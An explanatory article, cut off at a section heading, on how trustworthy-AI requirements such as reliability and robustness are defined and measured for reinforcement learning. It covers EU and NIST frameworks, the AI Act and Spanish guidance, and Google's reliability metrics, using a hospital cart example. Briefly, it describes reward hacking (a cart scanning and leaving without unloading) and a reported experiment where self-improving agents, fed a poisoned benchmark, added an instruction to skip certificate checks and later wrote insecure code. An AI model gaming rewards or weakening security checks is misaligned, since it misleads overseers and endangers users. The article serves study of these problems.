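# Trustworthy AI requirements and how they are measured in reinforcement learning

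## What trustworthy AI means and what can be measured in a learning algorithm

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training software by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have used RL to train Go-playing programs, robot controllers, and the language models behind chatbots. "Trustworthy AI" is a policy term that governments, standards bodies and researchers use for the qualities an AI system should have before people depend on it. Their lists nearly always include reliability and robustness, and many also include some form of benefit to society.

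Requirements such as robustness cannot be measured directly. To test whether a trained agent is robust, evaluators have to choose a computable quantity to represent robustness, a step social scientists call operationalisation. The choice is rarely obvious, and a system can score very well on the chosen quantity but still fail the people who needed it to be robust.

### How the frameworks define the words

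In Europe the usual starting point is the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which a panel of advisers, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, wrote for the European Commission. The group presented the final text in April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

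"Technical robustness and safety" requires systems to be resilient, secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, and to have a fallback plan for when something goes wrong. A test for one of these six properties does not necessarily measure the others. "Societal and environmental well-being" is even broader, requiring AI systems to benefit all human beings, including future generations. The group also wrote an assessment list, tested it with outside organisations in 2019, and published the final version in July 2020 as a self-assessment checklist for developers. A company can use a checklist to think about failures, but the checklist does not define how many are acceptable. Some of the same terms have since become part of the law in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act.

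The American counterpart is the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), also lists seven characteristics, though different ones. A trustworthy system must be "valid and reliable" and safe. It should also be "secure and resilient", meaning that it can withstand attacks and recover from mishaps. Someone must be accountable for the system and open about how it works, and people should be able to understand its outputs. The system should also protect privacy and be fair, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics.

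NIST's definitions, taken from an international technical specification, are more precise than any in the European summary. Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a stated period under stated conditions. Robustness is the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A thousand tests in one unchanging environment can therefore show that a system is reliable there but almost nothing about its robustness. NIST extends robustness to uses that nobody anticipated, and adds that in an unexpected setting a system should limit harm to people as well as maintain its performance.

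NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. The list could also change. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and NIST is still working on the revision.

Researchers have drawn up lists of their own. The computer scientist Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, starts from the older field of trustworthy computing and attaches a one-line question to each property. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, drew on 183 publications and settled on six requirements. The same words turn up in all four places, under different headings:

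| | European Commission | NIST | Wing | Kowald and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | part of technical robustness and safety | paired with validity | its own property: does the system do the right thing? | no heading of its own |
| Robustness | paired with safety | part of "valid and reliable" | its own property: how sensitive is the outcome to a change in the input? | paired with accuracy |
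| Resistance to attack | part of technical robustness and safety | "secure and resilient" | security | paired with privacy |
| Benefit to society | a requirement of its own | not one of the seven | only as ethical use of the outcome | underlies all six |

These differences in classification affect what a test result means. Suppose a vandal sticks tape on a road sign and a car misreads it. Under the European guidelines, that is a failure of technical robustness. NIST lists adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, among security concerns. Wing lists security separately, but her formal illustration of robustness is resistance to every change in the input below a certain size, which is how researchers on adversarial attacks usually define it. A company that calls its system robust may therefore mean that it performed well in the rain, or that it withstood an opponent looking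 for the worst possible input. Good performance in the rain is very weak evidence that a system would withstand such an opponent.

Kowald and colleagues also point out that technical requirements such as robustness can be assessed with established metrics and test procedures, whereas those that concern people call for ethical, legal and cultural judgment. This difference alone would probably lead researchers to measure robustness more often than benefit to society, regardless of which matters more.

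### A small reinforcement learning problem

Suppose a hospital wants a cart to carry medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. The cart can take a short ramp, where it sometimes tips over, or a long, flat corridor.

In RL, the *state* is the cart's situation, here its position. An *action* is a move it can make from there. After each action the cart receives a *reward*, say −1 for every step because time matters, +10 for reaching the ward, and −10 for tipping over, which ends the trip. *Transition probabilities* specify how likely each outcome of an action is. From the ramp, the next step brings the cart to the ward with probability 0.9 and tips it over with probability 0.1. These four elements make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an RL task. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the cart got there.

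A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the cart chooses an action in each state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network. One complete trip is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is its *return*. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the objective is to find the policy with the highest value of

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. With γ = 1, rewards simply add up.

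The ramp takes two steps. A successful trip returns 10 − 2 = 8 and a failed one −10 − 2 = −12, so the expected return is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−12) = 6. The corridor takes five steps and always succeeds, so its return is 10 − 5 = 5. An algorithm that correctly maximizes expected return will therefore send the cart over the ramp, where it will spill one load in ten.

The mathematics is correct, but expected return is an average, so small, frequent time savings can outweigh a rare disaster. A measure that focuses on the worst outcomes, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages them, would reverse the ranking of the two routes. The designers could also make the corridor score higher by setting the tipping penalty above 20. Whether the optimal cart is safe therefore depends on a penalty that the designers chose and that the hospital's patients probably don't know about.

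### Algorithm, policy and deployed system

The cart is not given any of these probabilities. It starts with a more or less random network and tries actions, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) writes learning in general as h = 𝒜(B, E), where 𝒜 is the learning system, E is the experience it learns from, B is its built-in preferences among the policies that fit that experience, and h is the resulting policy. The formula separates the learning system from the policy, which is useful because people often say that "the algorithm" is reliable when they have tested only the policy.

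In RL the agent produces much of E by its own actions, so chance events early in training can affect what it learns later. A cart that happens to tip over on its first few tries at the ramp may avoid it from then on, and so never gather the experience that would show the ramp usually works. This chance comes from a random seed, a number that sets the network's starting values and the cart's exploratory moves. Suppose the engineers train ten carts from ten seeds. Seven learn the ramp and two learn the corridor. One gets stuck early and learns to sit in the pharmacy, losing a point per step until the episode ends at step 20. The expected returns are 6 for each ramp cart, 5 for each corridor cart and −20 for the one that stays in the pharmacy, which gives an average of 3.2.

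The 3.2 describes the algorithm, not any one of the ten carts. A hospital that buys one finished cart and tests it properly can ignore the run that failed. But if the hospital plans to retrain the cart whenever the building changes, it relies on the algorithm each time, and a one-in-ten chance of a useless cart matters a great deal. Similarly, a developer who presents the best of ten runs has shown that the algorithm can produce a good policy, but not how often it does.

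Even under a fixed policy, such as always taking the ramp, a cart's behaviour varies from one trip to the next because the ramp does. Each execution of a fixed policy is called a rollout, and the quantity to measure here is the distribution over rollouts. Small samples can mislead, so a claim that a policy never failed in testing means little without the number of tests. A cart that tips over on one trip in ten has about a 35% chance of completing ten test trips without tipping over, but only about a one in 38,000 chance of completing a hundred.

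Even a million rollouts only show how the cart performs under test conditions. On the real ward, cleaners mop the ramp and nurses stack the boxes higher. If the cart tips over three times in ten there, the expected return on the ramp drops from 6 to 2, which makes the corridor the better route. People also react to the cart. Staff who have seen a spill may start walking beside it, which makes deliveries safer but uses up the time the cart was supposed to save. After fifty clean trips, staff may stop checking whether the medicines arrived. Patients depend on the cart, the ward and the staff together, and this whole system can be more or less reliable than the cart's policy.

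Wing expresses this in the notation of formal verification, where engineers prove mathematically that a system M satisfies a property P, written M ⊨ P. Often they have to include the environment and write E, M ⊨ P, where E stands for the system's surroundings, such as traffic and pedestrians for a car. For a learned model, Wing proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D states the proof's assumptions about data, including data the model has not yet met. She argues that nobody would want P to hold for every conceivable D, since a model is only meant to work for the sort of data the world produces. Someone therefore has to specify which data those are.

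The specification also needs checking because, as Wing observes, the assumptions that go into D may well be the ones that went into building the model. For the cart, D would include the 0.1 chance of tipping. If the engineers train and test in the same simulator and the 0.1 is wrong, the test will not reveal the error. Wing suggests checking D by separate statistical means, or starting with a specification simple enough for people to inspect and refining it from there. She leaves open how a proof about one component "lifts" to the whole system, and asks which properties can be established one component at a time.

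Some systems keep changing after release, so their test results can become outdated. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on agents that rewrite their own instructions. Roesner and Kohno contaminated a benchmark with tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. The system then added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A security test of the original version would not have detected this problem. Pu and colleagues conclude that when the procedure for making improvements itself changes, the safeguards and evaluations need to be checked again.

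### From a requirement to a number

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains how researchers can turn a concept such as fairness into a measurement, using methods from the social sciences that work just as well for robustness. A *construct* is something that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. Researchers use assumptions to infer it from things they can observe. *Construct validity* is how well the resulting measure captures what it is meant to measure.

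Measuring a person's height is a simpler example. Each reading equals the true height plus an error, ĥₙ = h + εₙ, and if the errors are as likely to be high as low, the average of many readings settles on h. But people on dating websites tend to overstate their height, men more often and by more than women, so collecting more profiles does not remove the bias. More rollouts do not remove bias either, so a million simulated trips over a dry ramp will estimate the wrong quantity very precisely.

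In a graver case, several American hospitals used software to pick out the patients who would gain most from extra care. The software predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for their needs. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, because they had less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose analysis Jacobs and Wallach report, found that only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. The harm came from using costs as a stand-in for needs, even if the software predicted costs perfectly well.

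Jacobs and Wallach call a measure reliable if it gives the same result twice when the thing measured has not changed. The term is confusing here because it describes the measure, not the AI system. In their example, a statistical model scored a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. RL scores can also vary widely from one seed to the next, but the cause is harder to identify. The variation may be noise in the measurement, or it may show that the algorithm itself is unreliable. Averaging across seeds is sensible if the variation is noise, but otherwise it hides the algorithm's unreliability.

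Validity takes more work to establish, and Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is a matter of degree. If the requirement is that the cart be reliable and the measure is its average return over a thousand trips, the measure looks plausible, but that is the least one can ask. It also rewards speed, so it tracks something besides reliability. Someone would have to check whether it predicts things that were not used to construct it, such as the number of incident reports from the ward. Agreement with other measures of reliability is encouraging only if those measures are sound. Jacobs and Wallach warn that scores from COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, would probably agree with those of rival tools that also count arrests in place of crimes. Two benchmarks built on the same shortcut will agree for the same reason.

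Any measure of an RL system should be judged by what it covers and what it leaves out. The average return covers time, arrivals and spills, but not whether the right medicine arrived or whether anyone had to jump out of the way. Such omissions are easy to miss when nobody has written down what the measured term means. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari find in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* that designers of fairness benchmarks often neglect to define what they are measuring.

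It also matters who chose the measure. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a firm that measures employees' quality by their past salary, and so builds existing gender and racial pay gaps into its idea of quality. Whoever set the cart's penalty for a spill at 10 decided how many spills to accept for each minute saved. A ward manager and a patient waiting for a dose might well have picked different numbers. Jacobs and Wallach would call this a dispute about values, and they object when such disputes take place inside the mathematics, where the people affected have little chance to take part. The objection is stronger for "benefit to society", which people understand in conflicting ways, than for "without failure", though someone still has to decide what counts as a failure.

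Finally, the score can go up while the requirement remains unmet. A faster motor that halves the penalty for each step raises the cart's expected return on the ramp from 6 to 7 but leaves the number of spills unchanged. If the +10 depends on a barcode scan at the ward door, a cart can learn to scan and leave without unloading, which is a simple case of reward hacking. The hospital could count spills instead of using returns, but then the cart that never leaves the pharmacy would tie for best of the ten with the two that use the corridor.

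## The EU AI Act's requirement of accuracy and robustness

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) turns part of the High-Level Expert Group's list into law. Apart from a few bans, its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or law enforcement (Annex III), or because it is part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device (Annex I). Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer.

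The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Its preamble cites delays in technical standards as one reason. Systems that reach the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

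The same regulation removed machinery from the part of Annex I where the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. This matters for RL because robots are among its main uses. The hospital cart from the previous section would probably count as machinery, so its maker would meet requirements matching Article 15 under the Machinery Regulation.

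### Article 15

Article 15 has five paragraphs, which AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, reprints in its guide to robustness. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life. The Act does not set a level for any of them. Under Article 8, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, so a cart that tips over on one trip in ten might be acceptable for carrying laundry but not medicines.

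"Consistently" is just as open to interpretation, since a system with a steady spill rate performs consistently even if that rate is high. The word matters more when a provider retrains its system, because test results for the original policy would not show that the new policy performs at the same level.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities, but sets no deadline.

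Under paragraph 3, the provider has to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind the figure, in the instructions for use. (Article 13 separately requires the instructions to cover robustness and cybersecurity.) The provider picks the metric. For a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, AESIA's guide defines accuracy as

(TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN),

where TP and TN are the positive and negative cases that the program gets right, and FP and FN are its false positives and false negatives. An RL agent has no answer key of this kind, because many sequences of actions may be acceptable and the effect of an action may only show several steps later. The cart's maker could declare that 90% of trips end at the ward. It could also declare an expected return of 6, which would be true but nearly useless to a hospital that did not know the rewards.

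Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people and other systems. Providers may achieve this robustness through redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans, which let a system interrupt its own operation safely. A program that screens job applications can easily do this by handing the file to a person. A cart that stops halfway up a ramp may roll back or block the way for a bed, so its designers have to work out how it can stop safely from every possible position.

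The same paragraph covers systems that keep learning after release. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. RL contains such a loop by design. For example, the cart avoids the ramp after a few spills and so learns nothing more about it. The rule applies only to learning after release, although the same loop can distort training before the cart goes on sale. AESIA recommends a somewhat broader reading that includes systems the provider retrains from time to time.

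Paragraph 5 covers attacks under cybersecurity. Systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The attacks listed include data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and adversarial examples. The expert group had put resistance to attack under technical robustness. The change has legal consequences because cybersecurity now has a route to compliance that robustness lacks. Under the new Article 42(3), a product that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

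For agents, it is hard to tell which failures fall under paragraph 4 and which fall under paragraph 5. A person can make the cart swerve by repeatedly stepping in front of it, without breaking into any system. Similarly, researchers trained opponents that beat a superhuman Go program using legal moves. Both cases might count as attacks under paragraph 5, but they might also be resilience problems under paragraph 4, because the failures come from interaction with people or other systems.

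### The standards that should supply the numbers

In EU product law, legislators usually state the essential requirements and leave the technical detail, including figures, to standards bodies. For high-risk AI, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) gives this work to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose joint committee on AI is JTC 21. Once the Commission cites one of their "harmonised" standards in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows that standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

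The 2025 request replaced one from May 2023, after CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays. It lists ten subjects, with separate entries for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and calls for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. The deadline was 31 August 2025, about ten weeks after the request. The request also defines the state of the art partly as what is "accepted as good practice in technology". A standard could therefore require only what competent companies already do, even if researchers knew of something better.

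The plan for standardising accuracy and robustness has changed twice. *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts from the European standardisation support project StandICT.eu, describes a single framework standard for logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. By May 2025 the framework had separate parts. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing by the German standards institute DIN, included a Part 2 on accuracy and robustness (draft prEN 18229-2). The comment period on that draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute.

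StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. A newer DIN entry still has the old title, but its abstract is about transparency, and the entry dates the draft to January 2027. Work on the original subjects began again on 4 August 2026, the date DIN gives for both Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness. Neither of those entries lists a draft text.

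AESIA's December 2025 guide names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness, but that document is now about transparency. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after the new projects began, and the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it again.

One standard, EN 18286, has completed the approval process. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates its approval to June 2026, while Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records its adoption on 12 July. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI. EVS, the Estonian standards body, links it mainly to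 Article 17, which covers the provider's internal procedures. EN 18286 does not set a limit on how often a cart may tip over, so a company can have excellent procedures for testing carts and recording the results and still sell one that tips over too often.

Parts 4 and 5 may not define it either. StandICT.eu describes Part 4 as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector. A single error rate could hardly suit both a hiring program and a medicine cart, so the standard is more likely to specify how providers should choose and justify a figure. The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 similarly offers a statistical methodology for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Common methods would still be useful, because a hospital could then compare carts from different makers.

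Whoever writes this guidance will influence how much error counts as acceptable. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, concerned the diversity of experts on the JTC 21 committee. The complainant had asked the Commission for documents on the experts' affiliations. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

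### The Spanish guide to robustness

Until the standards are available, providers have only guidance to follow. AESIA developed its non-binding guide in a Spanish pilot scheme for the Act, with help from the participants and outside experts. The guide divides robustness into five properties. All except reliability are also criteria in ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on formal methods for assessing neural networks.

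| Property | AESIA's definition, in brief | Example for the medicine cart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | later estimates agree with earlier ones | two rounds of testing give the same spill rate |
| Stability | the output changes only in a controlled way when inputs vary within a set domain | the cart takes the same route if its position sensor is off by a centimetre |
| Sensitivity | how far the output may vary when inputs change, usually as a numerical limit | a 1% error in the measured load changes the speed by at most 2% |
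| Relevance | how strongly each input affects the output | slope and load affect the speed, and the colour of the boxes does not |
| Reachability | whether a series of decisions leads to specified goals or failures | the cart reaches the ward without tipping over |

AESIA uses "reliability" to mean the consistency of estimates, which is close to what Jacobs and Wallach mean by a reliable measure. NIST uses it to mean performance without failure. A cart that tips over at a high but steady rate would therefore be reliable under AESIA's definition but not under NIST's.

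Stability and sensitivity overlap, but AESIA associates stability with tasks such as classification, where a small change in the input should not alter the answer. Sensitivity suits numerical outputs, and the guide's example is an insulin pump that must keep its doses within the manufacturer's limits.

Each property can be local or global. A local property concerns the neighbourhood of one known input. If a classifier f recognises a car in picture x₀, a local property might require it to recognise the car in slightly rotated copies as well:

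f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with d(x, x₀) ≤ ε,

where d measures how far apart two inputs are and ε is the largest change allowed, such as a rotation of five degrees. A pass tells the provider nothing certain about the next picture. A global property holds for every input in a specified range D. It cannot simply be the local rule applied everywhere, because a classifier with two categories has a border between them, and close to the border a tiny change has to flip the answer. A workable global property can limit the output instead:

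f(x) ∈ S for every x in D,

where S is a set of safe outputs, such as all speeds below walking pace. AESIA regards the two kinds as equally important for a high-risk system and expects providers to verify both. It also concedes that global properties are harder to specify, particularly when a single input, such as one pixel, has no meaning by itself.

The guide works through a local test for a program that detects false police reports. The worst mistake is to label a true report false, because the police may then mishandle it. AESIA worries that certain keywords could trigger that label. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports from its verification data and makes altered copies by randomly changing 5% of the words, using a broad Spanish word list. It then studies how much the program's output changes.

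This test could expose a program that reacts to single words. But a program that labelled every report true would also pass, so the result means little without a separate test of accuracy. Some changes of wording should change the verdict, such as deleting the word "not". Random changes are also a mild test, because someone trying to get a false report accepted would choose the ten words that helped most. AESIA does not specify how many altered copies of each report to make, or how many changed verdicts would be too many.

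Another check in the guide seems to conflict with the 5% test. The provider builds a function from word frequencies that gives the right answer for a control group of reports, then compares the program's verdicts with the function's, both inside and outside the group. Close agreement might only mean that the program also relies on the frequency of certain words, which is the weakness that the 5% test should expose.

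AESIA's general procedure leaves the decisive choices to the provider, who sets goals and metrics, plans and runs experiments, interprets the results, and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, the provider can add metrics, redesign the experiments or correct the analysis, and repeat the cycle until the system reaches the goal. This is sensible engineering, but a provider who keeps changing the test may eventually pass by luck. An inadequate system with a 5% chance of passing each of twenty independent tests has a 64% chance of passing at least one. The guide's suggestions for certification are weaker still. They include the Hippocratic License and RAIL, software licences that restrict harmful uses but provide no evidence of how well a system performs.

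### What the guide offers for reinforcement learning

In practice, stability, sensitivity and relevance are mostly tests of a single output. An RL agent makes a series of decisions, and small disturbances accumulate. If a sensor error changes the agent's action at 1% of steps, independently each time, there is only about a 37% chance that a 100-step episode has no changed actions. The damage from a changed action depends on where it happens. A wrong turn delays a cart by a few seconds in an empty corridor but can tip it over at the edge of a ramp.

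Reachability is the property that fits an acting agent, because it applies to the whole sequence. AESIA defines it for systems that perceive the state of their environment, act, and evaluate the effect, which is essentially the cycle of an MDP, and calls it "multi-step accuracy". The guide gives no formula, but the requirement could be written as

P(the agent reaches G within T steps and avoids F) ≥ p,

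where G is a set of goal states, F is a set of failure states, and P is the probability under the agent's policy. For the cart, G is the ward and F is tipping over. If T is 5 or more, the ramp cart scores 0.9 and the corridor cart scores 1. The cart that never leaves the pharmacy scores 0, even though it never spills anything. Expected return ranked the ramp above the corridor, and a count of spills could not separate the corridor cart from the one in the pharmacy, so this measure is better than both.

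The result still depends on how the designers define T and F. If they set T to 4, the corridor cart also scores 0, and the ramp becomes the only acceptable route. A cart that knocks over a visitor and then reaches the ward on time counts as a success unless the designers include collisions in F.

AESIA's annex of metrics contains nothing comparable. It lists measures for classification, scoring systems and numerical prediction, but has no heading for RL. Most of its entries are ordinary performance measures, which indicate robustness only if the provider compares their values before and after a disturbance. The annex even treats a low Hamming loss (the fraction of labels a program gets wrong) as a sign of greater robustness.

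AESIA does cover RL in the annex's discussion of tests. It suggests applying disturbing forces to an agent, or influencing it to take the worst possible action, and observes that an adversary can reduce an agent's performance just by being part of its environment. The person who steps in front of the cart fits this description. But the passage is largely about training agents to be more robust, and AESIA doesn't specify how large the disturbance should be or how to measure success. Later, in a single sentence, AESIA recommends testing in simulation and in the real world with metrics adapted to the task, and refers readers to two software toolkits for RL research, one of which, Stable-Baselines3, is a library of algorithm implementations.

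The advice on monitoring is easier to apply, but it has to allow for changes in the cart's policy. AESIA distinguishes a change in the inputs, P(X), from a change in what follows from the same input, P(Y|X). When cleaners mop the ramp, P(Y|X) changes, because the same move now tips the cart over more often. P(X) changes whenever the cart's policy does, because a cart that starts taking the corridor passes through different places. An alarm that responded to every change in P(X) would therefore go off each time the cart learned a new route, even if the hospital had stayed the same.

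Outside organisations called notified bodies check some high-risk products. The 2026 regulation lists codes for their areas of competence, including one for "AI systems that learn from their environment", which probably covers most RL. Another code covers emerging technologies, including agentic AI. A notified body could therefore be officially competent to assess an RL system before an official measure exists.

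### Acceptable risk and trust

Some critics doubt that meeting requirements like these would make AI trustworthy. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argue that the Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Article 9 requires providers to reduce a system's risks until the remaining risk is acceptable, and for most Annex III uses the provider then checks its own compliance. But people decide whether to trust a system, and they may distrust one that deserves their trust or trust one that does not. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude that the EU's idea of trust is too simple and that it is uncertain whether the EU can engineer trust among citizens.

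A defender of the Act could argue that a product law does not have to produce trust. Regulators must decide whether a product may go on sale, so they need a line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and hardly anyone objects to such a line for lifts. If the Act keeps bad systems off the market, it is useful however people feel about the rest. This argument supports the Act's method but not its vocabulary. Lifts are an easy case because passengers and engineers largely agree on what counts as a failure. Patients and a cart's manufacturer may disagree about how many spills to accept in exchange for faster delivery, and the Act leaves the first judgment to the manufacturer. Deciding on an "appropriate level" of robustness involves the same kind of judgment, which a more precise estimate of the spill rate would not settle.

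Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, objects to calling AI trustworthy. He considers three philosophical accounts of trust. Under the rational account, trusting someone means expecting, based on evidence, that they will do what you need. The affective account also requires them to act out of goodwill, and the normative account requires them to be answerable for what they do. AI can satisfy only the rational account, which Ryan considers a form of reliance rather than trust. He also argues that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

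*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust without relying on goodwill. A user trusts an AI model when she accepts being vulnerable to it because she expects it to uphold a particular contract, explicit or implied. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can uphold it. The same cart can therefore be trustworthy about reaching the ward but not about getting there within five minutes.

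They call trust warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and this can be tested. Suppose that, in a trial with empty boxes, the hospital made the cart tip over on three trips in ten instead of one. If the nurses who worked with it trusted it as much as before, their trust must have come from something else, perhaps the cart's friendly design.

Ryan could accept all of this and still call it reliance. The word makes little difference to measurement, because evaluators can test whether a system upholds a stated contract under either name. It does matter for responsibility, because a cart cannot be held responsible for a broken contract. The Act is closer to Ryan on this point, since it places duties on providers and deployers. By the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, the contract in Article 15 is incomplete. A hospital cannot test "an appropriate level of robustness" until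 someone has specified the failures, the conditions and the required success rate. It could test, for example, the claim that a cart reaches the ward within five minutes, without tipping over, on 99 trips out of 100.

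## Google's reliability metrics for reinforcement learning algorithms

Real RL algorithms can vary as much as the one in the invented hospital example, where ten carts learned three different policies from one algorithm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with the algorithm TRPO, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much (p = 0.0016) that a reader could have taken them for the results of two different algorithms.

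There are 126 ways to split ten runs in half, and many would probably look less dramatic. But a researcher with only five runs cannot tell whether they are typical, and at the time nobody seemed to use more than five. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) point out in *How Many Random Seeds?* that every paper on deep RL (RL with neural networks) that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

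Scores also depended on the software used. With the same settings, TRPO scored 1,939 on HalfCheetah in its original code, 834 in a second implementation and 205 in a third. A larger policy network reduced the average score of PPO, another popular algorithm, from 2,201 to −1,180. A published score therefore describes an algorithm together with its code, settings and seeds. Henderson and colleagues recommended more runs, significance tests and full disclosure of settings, but they did not propose a way to measure an algorithm's reliability.

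Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) proposed seven reliability metrics in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Most of the team worked at Google Research, which released free software to calculate them.

### Seven measures

Performance can vary over time within a training run, from one training run to another, and from one rollout of a trained policy to the next. For each kind of variation, Chan and colleagues measure dispersion (the width of the distribution) and risk (how bad its lower end is).

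| Where performance varies | Dispersion | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over time, within a training run | interquartile range of the changes in score, within a sliding window | short-term: CVaR of the changes in score; long-term: CVaR of the drawdown |
| Across training runs | interquartile range of the runs' smoothed scores | CVaR of the runs' final scores |
| Across rollouts of a fixed policy | interquartile range of the rollouts' scores | CVaR of the rollouts' scores |

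The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Chan and colleagues prefer it to the standard deviation because training scores rarely follow a bell curve. They often cluster at two levels, one near the starting score and the other near the final one. The IQR ignores the worst quarter of the results, so the risk measures use conditional value at risk, a quantity from finance:

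CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)],

where VaR_α(X) is the score that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. With α = 10%, CVaR is the average of the worst tenth.

The measures over time need some preparation, because an algorithm that is learning ought to change. Suppose ten evaluations during one training run give scores of 0, 20, 40, 60, 55, 50, 45, 40, 60 and 80. The IQR of these scores would mostly reflect the improvement from 0 to 80. Chan and colleagues therefore replace each score with its change since the previous evaluation,

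y′ₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁,

which gives 20, 20, 20, −5, −5, −5, −5, 20 and 20. This is called differencing. They calculate the IQR of these changes within a sliding window, and the short-term risk from the worst of them, here −5.

No single drop in this run looks serious, yet between the fourth and eighth evaluations the agent loses a third of its score. The drawdown captures this loss by comparing each score with the highest one so far:

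D_T = R_T − max R_t for t ≤ T.

At the eighth evaluation, the drawdown is 40 − 60 = −20. The dispersion measure does not detect this decline, because a window covering only the four drops contains four identical changes and so has an IQR of 0. An algorithm that gets steadily worse can therefore have a perfect score for dispersion over time.

Differencing suits curves in which random shocks accumulate, as in a random walk. Chan and colleagues checked this assumption on training curves from Atari games. A standard test rejected the random-walk hypothesis for 72% of the original curves and 92% of the differenced ones. They concluded that the original curves behave roughly like accumulated shocks, but the 72% rejection rate seems to be evidence against this for most of them. They argue more convincingly that differencing has no settings to adjust, so researchers cannot tune it to make their own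 algorithm look good.

The measures across runs are useful to a hospital that plans to retrain its cart. To compute them, Chan and colleagues first smooth each training curve so that brief fluctuations within a run do not count as differences between runs. A hospital that has bought a finished cart needs the measures across rollouts instead.

### Two algorithms, ten runs

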